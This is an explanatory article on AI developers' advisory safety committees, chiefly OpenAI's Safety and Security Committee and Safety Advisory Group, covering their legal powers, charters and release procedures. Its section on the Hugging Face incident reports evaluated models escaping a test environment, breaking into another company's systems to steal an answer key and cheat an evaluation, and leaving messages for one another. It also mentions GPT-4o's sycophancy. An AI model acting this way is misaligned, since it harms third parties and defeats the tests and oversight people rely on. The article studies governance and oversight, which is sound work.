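# Safety committees that advise AI developers' boards without power to decide

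## What an advisory safety committee is and where it sits in a company

An advisory safety committee is a standing group that reviews safety questions for a company's board or executives and gives them recommendations. Several AI developers, including OpenAI, have one. The members can question the evidence and warn against a plan, but whoever receives their advice may lawfully reject or ignore it.

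Suppose a developer finishes a new model, and its safety committee concludes from the test results that the protections against misuse are too weak and recommends waiting. The chief executive can read the recommendation, disagree, and release the model the same week without breaking any rule.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version of the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations, while the chief executive or a delegate is responsible for "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". The policy requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a highly capable model, but the chief executive or delegate decides what counts as sufficient and may do so without hearing from the SAG. Only the board of directors can reverse the decision. These terms may change, as Constantin (2026) reported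 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* in August 2026 that a new version was on the way.

### Who decides in a company

Company law gives the board the power that such a committee lacks. In Delaware, the American state where OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large companies are incorporated, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places a corporation's business under the board's direction. Shareholders elect the directors, can normally remove them by majority vote with or without cause, and vote on a few fundamental matters such as mergers. They do not run the company, which is the first point made in Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching note on the statute. The board chooses the chief executive, or sets the rules for choosing one, and leaves most daily decisions to that person, usually including whether to release a model.

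A board can also delegate its powers to a committee of its own members. The Delaware statute lets such a committee exercise nearly all of the board's powers, except changing the bylaws and acting on certain matters that need a shareholder vote. The bylaws or the resolution that creates the committee determine which powers it gets. If the resolution delegates release decisions, the committee's vote counts as the board's vote, but if it only asks the committee to review and recommend, the same directors can only advise.

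Only directors can sit on a committee of this kind, so a safety engineer or outside professor who is not a director cannot hold board powers through one. Section 141 does not require a board to take advice, but directors who rely on advice in good faith gain some legal protection.

Large developers are groups of companies, so it matters which board receives the advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law. Under its terms, material changes to the framework go to both the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

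### Board committee, management committee, outside council

A board committee consists of directors. The full board appoints them to the committee and can remove them from it, but it normally cannot remove them as directors, because that power belongs to the shareholders, who also elect them. The committee advises the full board, and unlike other advisers, its members also vote when the board decides. Three committee members on a board of nine need to persuade only two colleagues to have a majority. The SSC is a board committee. In a progress report for the 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's task as oversight of major model releases.

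A management committee consists of employees and executives and answers to the chief executive. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which advises the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year and may be reappointed, so leadership can remove a critic without a dismissal by letting the term expire.

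In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier define an ethics board broadly, as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and most of the paper applies to safety committees too. They think a body made up of employees can get information more easily, because its members know the company and the people in it. But senior management or the board of directors can disband it at will, and members who argue for unwelcome measures have little protection from reprisals.

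An outside council consists of experts who are neither directors nor employees. The company usually picks the first members and can usually end the arrangement, subject to any contract it has signed. It also chooses whether the council advises the board, an executive or a product team. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI would set up a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group to bring experienced cyber defenders into close collaboration with its own teams. Members of such a council risk less than insiders by speaking plainly, since their main job is elsewhere, but they have less information because they depend on public sources and what the company shares.

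A contract can give an outside council binding power over a company. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board with binding power. But if Meta refused to comply, the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract.

### Recommendation, approval, veto and delay

A safety committee's power is easier to judge from what happens to a planned release if the committee objects, and if it does nothing, than from the company's description of the committee. Companies use words such as "oversight" and "review", which can apply to committees with or without the power to decide.

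| The committee's power | If it objects | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The release may go ahead | The release may go ahead |
| Approval | The release stops | The release stops |
| Veto | The release stops | The release may go ahead |
| Delay | The release waits until the hold ends | The release may go ahead |

Requiring the committee's approval is the most demanding arrangement for the company, because a committee that lacks time or information can withhold its consent. OpenAI explicitly ruled this out for the SAG, saying the group has no ability to "filibuster". The strength of a power to delay depends on how the delay can be ended. If only the committee can lift the hold, it has something close to a veto, but if the chief executive can lift it after a week, the committee can guarantee only a week's delay. Approval and veto powers can also have exceptions. Schuett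 and colleagues give the example of a contract that lets the company's directors override an ethics board if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did.

### Formal and real authority

Advisers often get their way even though they have no power to decide. The best-known explanation comes from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Their 1997 paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* separates formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions).

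In their model, a principal holds the right to decide, and an agent investigates and proposes. A board and its management are one example. Several projects are available. They look alike at first, and at least one would turn out badly. Learning which is which takes effort, and either party may fail. If the principal knows the facts, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposes. If she doesn't, she can do nothing, choose blindly or accept the agent's proposal. Accepting is her best option as long as the agent's aims overlap enough with her own.

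Suppose a board must choose among four plans for launching a model, with advice from an adviser who has no vote (the numbers here are invented). The directors study the test results well enough to judge for themselves in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, the adviser understands the results nine times in ten and the board adopts the adviser's proposal, which amounts to 72% of all cases. In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough and the board launches nothing. If *E* is the chance that the board is informed and *e* the chance that the adviser is, the adviser steers a share of (1 − *E*) × *e* of the decisions.

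The share grows when the principal has too much to do or too little time. It also affects how hard the adviser works. In the model, an agent who expects the principal to look into everything herself puts in less effort because his findings are less likely to matter. By the same reasoning, a safety committee that expects a well-briefed chief executive to overrule it would have less reason to investigate.

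How far this applies to model releases is debatable. Aghion and Tirole's principal hears from one agent, whereas a chief executive hears from the safety committee and the product team, and also sees the sales figures. Real authority may well go to whoever ran the tests, which may not be the committee. An uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model would also rather do nothing than pick a project blindly, whereas a company with a launch date may release its AI model by default when nobody is sure.

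OpenAI had a similar experience in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, and its trials with users had gone well. It launched the update, later withdrew it, and described the launch as "the wrong call". Safety committees share the difficulty these testers faced. The testers had what Aghion and Tirole call soft information, which the recipient cannot check, and OpenAI gave more weight to numbers.

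Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. People with no formal right to stop a release can evidently still delay one.

### Ten questions to ask of a charter

A committee's charter is the document that sets its task, membership, powers and procedure. It fixes the committee's formal authority and much of what its real authority depends on, such as access to information and time to use it. Schuett and colleagues sorted the choices a company faces here into five groups: the body's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and its resources. Most of the questions below come from their list, but those about deadlines, replies and bypassing go beyond it.

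1. What triggers a review? A committee that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency. The charter should also settle who decides whether a borderline case needs review. At OpenAI the SAG makes that call itself, which is one of the few final decisions it has.

2. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them? Schuett and colleagues would let a body choose its own later members. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never because of the substance of a member's decisions.

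3. What information may the members demand? Without a right to documents they see what management chooses to show them. Management can leave things out, send papers late or bury the important page in a long report, and it need not intend any of this for the effect to be the same.

4. What staff and budget do they have? The range is wide. Meta's Oversight Board had $20 million a year. Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year and another $5,000 per meeting attended. Money that comes straight from the company also gives the company a lever.

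5. What form does the advice take? A written recommendation with reasons and a record of dissent is harder to wave away than a remark in a meeting, and easier to check afterwards.

6. By when must the advice arrive, and must the company wait for it? Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who get involved only once the documents reach them usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. A committee that receives test results the evening before a launch is in the same position.

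7. Who receives it? Advice that passes through a manager can change on the way. In 2023 two reviewers at Google recommended blocking the release of Bard, the company's chatbot. Business Insider relayed a *New York Times* report in which unnamed sources alleged that the reviewers' director had removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks. The director replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a committee of senior leads, which chose a limited experimental launch.

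8. Must the recipient respond? Under a duty to respond, whoever rejects a recommendation has to say so and give reasons. The recipient keeps the whole of the decision and loses only the option of silence.

9. What does the company publish? It might be the charter alone, an annual summary, or each recommendation with the reply. Axon's board published two annual reports. Meta's Oversight Board circulates minutes among its members and does not release them.

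10. What happens if the company bypasses the committee? In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned.

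## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, first as adviser and then with power to delay releases

OpenAI's board created the SSC on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions" (OpenAI, 2024). For its first sixteen weeks, the committee could only give advice. The company had recently begun training its next leading model and was under criticism. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had resigned not long before and had complained that OpenAI neglected safety in favour of "shiny products" (Morris, 2024).

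The committee began with nine members. Four were directors: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other five were senior staff: Aleksander Madry (head of preparedness), Lilian Weng (safety systems), John Schulman (alignment science), Matt Knight (security) and Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist). Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June when he became a director. OpenAI also planned to consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

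Six of the nine members were Altman or people who worked for him. He would help write the advice, vote on it as a director, and then run the company that had to carry it out. The staff knew the models first-hand, which outside directors usually don't. But because five of its members were employees, the SSC could hardly have held board powers under Delaware law.

OpenAI gave few details about how the committee would work. The committee's first task was to evaluate and develop the company's safety processes within 90 days, but OpenAI did not explain which later decisions would count as critical or who would bring them to the committee. It also did not say whether the five employees had a vote or whether a release had to wait for the committee's view. It did not state that the board had to respond to advice it disagreed with.

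OpenAI promised that once the board had reviewed the committee's first recommendations, it would publicly share an update on the "adopted recommendations" in a manner consistent with safety and security. The promise did not cover rejected recommendations, which are the best evidence that a committee gives unwelcome advice. If the board rejected three of eight recommendations, for example, the public would see only the five it adopted, and the acceptance rate would look like 100%.

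### The 2024 review and the power to delay

The 90 days ended in late August, and on 16 September OpenAI published *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), which presents the committee's recommendations in five areas and commits the company to adopting them.

In the first area, governance, the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. On security, OpenAI would separate internal information more strictly, hire more people for round-the-clock security work, and consider a centre for AI companies to share intelligence about threats. On transparency, the company pointed to the safety reports it already published with its models and promised to look for more ways to explain its work. The fourth area was cooperation with outsiders, including independent testers, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the American and British AI safety institutes. The fifth was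 a single safety framework with clearly defined criteria for launching a model, which the SSC would have to approve.

All but the first and last of these commitments are hard to fail, because some of the work had already happened and a promise to "explore" or "look for" something leaves little to check. OpenAI published its own summary of each area without the committee's wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board softened a recommendation before adopting it. The company did not mention rejecting any recommendations, but it had never promised to disclose rejections.

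Altman, Taylor and the five employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Morris saw Altman's removal as an attempt to address concerns about conflicts of interest. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it would receive regular reports on models already in use. The committee had just reviewed the evaluation results for o1, a new reasoning model, but OpenAI did not publish the committee's assessment.

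The SSC also gained a power beyond advice. It would, "along with the full board", oversee model launches and have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The quoted phrase is ambiguous. The committee and the full board might each have been able to delay a release alone, or they might have had to act together, in which case the committee still had to persuade the other directors and had gained little. In February 2025 OpenAI described the committee's authority to delay a release without mentioning the full board. That favours the first reading, though a single sentence in a progress report is weak evidence.

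OpenAI also did not explain who decides that a concern has been resolved, and therefore who can end a delay. The company's leadership continued to make ordinary release decisions with advice from the SAG, and OpenAI gives the SSC oversight of those decisions.

### What California and Delaware added

OpenAI's reorganisation gave the committee's power a firmer legal basis. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, which later controlled a profit-making business. In 2024 the company proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of that business. State attorneys general supervise charities, and in Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, spent about a year reviewing the plans.

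In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised version. The business became a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains several commitments about the SSC. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not to the company whose models it reviews. It can require "mitigation measures", including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security issues, committee members and the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

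The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and cannot be a director of the company. He can observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same safety information as the company's directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same commitments as California's on all these points.

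A Californian clause may give the SSC more than a power to halt releases. Under it, the company and the nonprofit were to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A release that needs approval must wait until the committee grants it, even if no member objects. Whether a particular model needs approval or can only be halted depends on the contract's wording, including how broadly it defines safety and security. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general but did not have to publish it.

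Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The California agreement supports him by stating that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. The larger change was that these powers became harder to remove. In 2024 they rested on a board resolution and a post on the company's website. The agreement with California ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court hears disputes about it. The nonprofit must also notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, although the agreement gives him no express right to refuse the change.

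Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, still thought the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. But its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, partly because of the power to halt releases. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

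Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases" until the company had put certain protections in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

### Two formal requests for delay

In May 2026, Kolter testified about the committee's requests for delays at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against Altman and the company. A September report by Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted the transcript, in which Kolter said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and the wait had delayed the model. He said there had been no pushback. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial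 for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

This is the best public evidence that the committee has any effect, and it weakens Weissman's objection. The informal delays may be the more telling evidence. If a release slips because the committee is still waiting for data, the company is in practice holding the model until the committee finishes, which looks more like a power of approval than a right to object. It also means members can slow a launch just by asking a hard question, without voting against anyone.

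The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Management may accept that the committee has the last word, or both requests may have been easy to grant, for instance because the launch date was still flexible. In his quoted answers, Kolter does not identify the models, the dates, the length of the delays or the concerns behind them. A three-day wait for a missing test result would be very different from a three-month wait for better protections. He also spoke of requests, as he had in the interview, although the agreements give the committee authority to require a halt. He may have been using the word loosely.

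The committee had held the power to delay releases for about twenty months when Kolter testified. A co-founder's lawsuit against the company made the use of that power public.

### What remains unpublished

Three documents would answer many of the remaining questions, but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had published none of them by September 2026. The first is the nonprofit board's resolution of 15 September 2024, which set out the SSC's authority and is the closest thing the committee has to a charter. The Californian agreement quotes only one phrase from it, about overseeing "safety and security processes and practices". The second is the contract on the approval right, and the third is an agreement about the staff and services that the company must provide to the nonprofit.

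As a result, anyone can read that the committee may halt a release, but only a few people can read which matters must be brought to it. A decision to train a model in a new way may or may not count as a safety matter. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and nobody outside could answer from the published text.

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported the views of Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit and tax law. She thought the agreements gave stronger protection than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. But she said it was very hard to judge how well such a company was governed because the law required it to disclose so little.

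### Staff and overlapping directors

The SSC's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. It still had no chief executive in September. A year before, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode who co-wrote the report, had told the Associated Press he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

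There is no public evidence that the committee has staff, but OpenAI may not have announced any. The company also has plenty of people who can brief the members. Kolter testified that about 200 employees worked on safety, according to Lopatto and Field. Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of work differently in court. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

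OpenAI has a reasonable case on the first point, since it would make little sense for the nonprofit to build a second safety department and repeat every test. But reviewing someone else's results also takes skill, and a member with no assistant has to rely on what the company's employees choose to include in the briefing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the SSC has formal authority over a release, but whoever prepares the briefing may have much of the real authority.

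The Californian agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit reasonable services and resources for its mission, including employees, free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee is short of staff, a refusal by the company can't fully explain the shortage, because the nonprofit's directors could overrule the refusal.

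However, the two boards have mostly the same members. In early September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of the six, SSC member D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. Kolter, Nakasone and Seligman are not among the six.

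This overlap has some use, since a director who sits on both boards knows the company's plans without a special briefing. But the same director has a duty to the company as a business for most purposes and must put that aside on questions of safety. Aprill doubted how well people could do this. With so many directors serving on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The California agreement requires such directors to take annual training on their separate duties. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

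In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had clear formal authority to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. Four days after the dismissal, following an employee revolt and pressure from investors, he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a safety concern, so the episode did not directly test safety oversight. Delaying one model is also a far smaller step than dismissing the chief executive. But a long halt to an important release would cost the same employees and investors a great deal of money, and nothing Kolter described in court shows that the committee has tried one.

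### The Hugging Face incident

A more serious test came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to steal an answer key to cheat on an evaluation, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other state attorneys general. Around 700 AI agents carried out more than 17,000 separate actions in the attack over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

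A timeline that Not For Private Gain assembled from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports includes earlier signs. In May a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were leaving messages for one another, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". A week later the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July.

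Not For Private Gain concluded that the attack was probably foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to see in a timeline written afterwards than it was in June, and Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. Still, someone at OpenAI decided to carry on after each of these signs, and those decisions were about safety and security, which is the SSC's field.

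It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the escapes. Kolter and his colleagues may have heard in May or June and accepted the company's response, or they may have learned in July with everyone else. They could have learned that late without anyone concealing the escapes, because the briefings OpenAI described in 2024 were tied to major releases and these models were still in testing. Kolter also receives the safety information that goes to the company's directors, but it would not have included the escapes if nobody thought a few strange messages were worth the directors' time.

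The committee's remit includes testing. Both attorneys general recorded that it oversees the company's practices in "model development and deployment", and testing is part of development. But its best-known power, to delay releases, applies at release, and a model may already have done the damage by then. To prevent an attack like this one, the committee would have needed to receive reports of smaller failures as they happened, and would probably also have needed someone with time to read them.

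More is known about the SSC's role afterwards, because OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. The company published a technical report on 26 August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published the results of a short independent investigation the same day. It is not publicly known what the committee asked for or whether it demanded any changes.

Meanwhile, OpenAI slowed work on another model, Astra. On 7 August, the company said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing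 a model over cyber risks. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman, called the pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI attributed the slowdown to its safety framework, which leaves such decisions to the chief executive. The SSC may have pressed for the pause, agreed to it or just heard about it. Its role in the later delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Beaumont traced to concerns among researchers, is also unclear.

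The framework was out of date. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to update it before any model reached the critical level, but announced an update only in August 2026, after the attack and the first findings about Astra. Not For Private Gain also pointed out that the text still did not mention the SSC's power to require protections or stop a release.

### Who briefs the committee

The SSC's dependence on employees became a bigger problem as safety staff left. Axios listed Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and three other senior people in safety or ethics roles among recent departures. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

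In October 2026 three dismissed safety researchers wrote directly to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that their sudden dismissals made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Mikita Balesni was also involved. All three deny leaking to the press and say they believed they had acted within the company's rules, some of which were still being written at the time.

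That is one side's account of a personnel dispute, and it can't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. Whatever the reasons were, their worry about the effect on others matters to the SSC, because a committee without its own investigators learns about problems from people like these. If employees believe that speaking frankly about safety could get them fired, the committee's members will get a more reassuring picture than the facts support, and may not be able to tell. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors. The company announced the first phase of that programme in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

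### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on testing AI models for the US government. He still advises the government, and the foundation announced that in that role he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

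He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment met California's requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, less than two months before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, called this the "bare minimum" because nine of eleven directors still sat on both boards. If the SSC's other members have not changed, two of its five members now serve only the nonprofit, a larger share than on the nonprofit's board, and they need one more vote for a majority.

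The appointment is also evidence against the idea that OpenAI wants a compliant committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI praised his independence when it announced the appointment, and argued that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" strengthen the nonprofit's governance. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members, the board and the company's leaders took these issues.

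He also asked the world to judge OpenAI, and every other developer, by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can apply that standard to a model or a security breach, but hardly to the SSC while its proceedings are confidential. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, because a public debate about an unreleased model's hacking abilities could help attackers, and members may speak more freely in private. Those reasons are weaker for withholding a simple count of delays, as Kolter showed when he gave one in open court.

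### The missing annual report

The agreement with California could have made some of this information about the committee public, because it obliges the company to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain found that no report had appeared by early September 2026. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed in late October, and none appears to have come out by early December.

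Even a report delivered on time might not help much, because the agreement does not require the company to mention the SSC, and a report on medical research and new products might count as progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain asked for more detail, including when and how the committee had used its powers, what it knew before the Hugging Face attack, and figures for its money and staff that readers could compare from year to year.

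According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, formally demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

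## OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023 along with the first Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's 2025 announcement of the current version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, describes the group as a "cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". The framework does not set the number of members or explain how they vote.

The policy covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes existing dangers significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected computers. A model with Critical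 capability creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Models at either threshold need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

### One model's path through the procedure

Suppose OpenAI has trained a new model that is very good at programming. Staff first run automated tests, each with a warning score they chose in advance. Suppose the warning score for a set of hacking tasks is 60%, and the model gets 70%. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the SAG.

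The SAG can now conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that the evidence is too thin to tell. The score alone isn't enough to decide, because the framework calls for a judgement on all the evidence. In this case the SAG asks for a "deep dive", and outside experts spend two weeks attacking practice networks with the model's help. They break in, and the SAG concludes that the model has High cyber capability.

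Staff then write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. It must cover both malicious users and a misaligned model, meaning one that does damage without anyone asking it to. In the imagined example, the model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and a monitoring system flags suspicious accounts within an hour.

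OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure, so the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has to judge whether the safeguards are enough. The SAG also considers what other companies have released, since a new model adds less danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. It has promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor.

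The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend release, ask for more tests of the model's protections, or find the protections insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a narrower release. Suppose it recommends giving the model only to vetted security companies for the first three months. The chief executive or a delegate can adopt that recommendation, shorten the three months to one, or release the model to everybody.

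### Review by the board

The SSC can review the decision and require reports from the company's leadership, and the board can reverse the decision or order a different course. But no decision goes to the committee automatically, even when the chief executive has rejected the SAG's advice. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes", which could mean a copy of every recommendation or only an occasional briefing.

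The framework also has no waiting period, so by the time the directors object, millions of people may be using the model. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as it did with the GPT-4o update, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) people have already downloaded.

It is unclear which board the framework means. OpenAI wrote the text before its reorganisation, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that it still does not reflect the split between the company and the nonprofit. This ambiguity may matter little in practice, because the SSC's power to halt releases does not depend on the framework.

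### The group's weak and strong points

Leadership appoints the SAG's members, including the chair, who "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". The group's official advice can therefore be to release a model even if every member except the chair wants to hold it back. The framework does not require the chair to pass on the majority's view.

Because leadership may decide without the SAG, the group's requests for more tests do not hold up a launch. Such requests from the SSC have delayed models, according to Kolter. OpenAI has a fair reason for its rule against a "filibuster", because an advisory group that never finished its review could block even an urgent fix. A deadline would also prevent that, and it would guarantee the SAG time to finish.

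The SAG must also try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is partly sensible, because a request to repair one flaw is more likely to succeed than a request to stop everything. But weighing safety against disruption is already the chief executive's job. If the SAG softens its advice first, its recommendations would probably be accepted more often, but the chief executive would start from a compromise and might compromise again.

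The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) must give reasons for its recommendations, and OpenAI promises to document them. The group may seek independent expert opinions. It also approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm. This power gets little attention but may matter a lot, because testers mostly look for dangers that someone has already described. If a severe risk develops suddenly, OpenAI can ask the SAG for an urgent review, and the chair should work with leadership on an immediate response.

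Employees may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This access is probably the group's best protection, because a chief executive who overrules the SAG has to expect that the company's researchers can find out, and many of them could easily work elsewhere. Employees can also report suspected violations of the framework, although rejecting the SAG's advice is not a violation.

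For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasoning for the decision, with redactions where necessary. This resembles a duty to respond to advice, except that OpenAI does not promise to publish what the SAG recommended.

### What changed after the first version

The December 2023 beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already gave the chief executive the final decision and ruled out a filibuster (OpenAI, 2023). Under it, the SAG's chair sent each case to leadership with proposed next steps and shared it with the board, so the directors could see when the chief executive rejected the advice. The 2025 version drops the requirement to share cases with the board.

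| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Reports to the board | Monthly, and without the board having to ask | The SSC has "visibility" and may require reports |
| Choice of SAG members | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors examine the evaluations | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
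| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | No longer a priority |

The old condition for release was less strict than it looks, because leadership also had the final say on the risk scores. The 2025 version also improved the evidence on protections. OpenAI used to test them by repeating its capability tests on the protected model, an approach it later called flawed. The Safeguards Report is meant to give separate evidence for each protection instead.

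Dropping the monthly report is harder to defend. A regular summary of test results and misuse would have been a natural way to tell directors about the small failures that came before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI may still send one, but the framework no longer requires it. The company's list of key changes mentions the drills but not the monthly reports or the consultation on appointments.

The first version also described a pause in development or deployment as a possibly necessary "last resort". The 2025 version omits that remark. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of models with Critical capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

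### The version now in force

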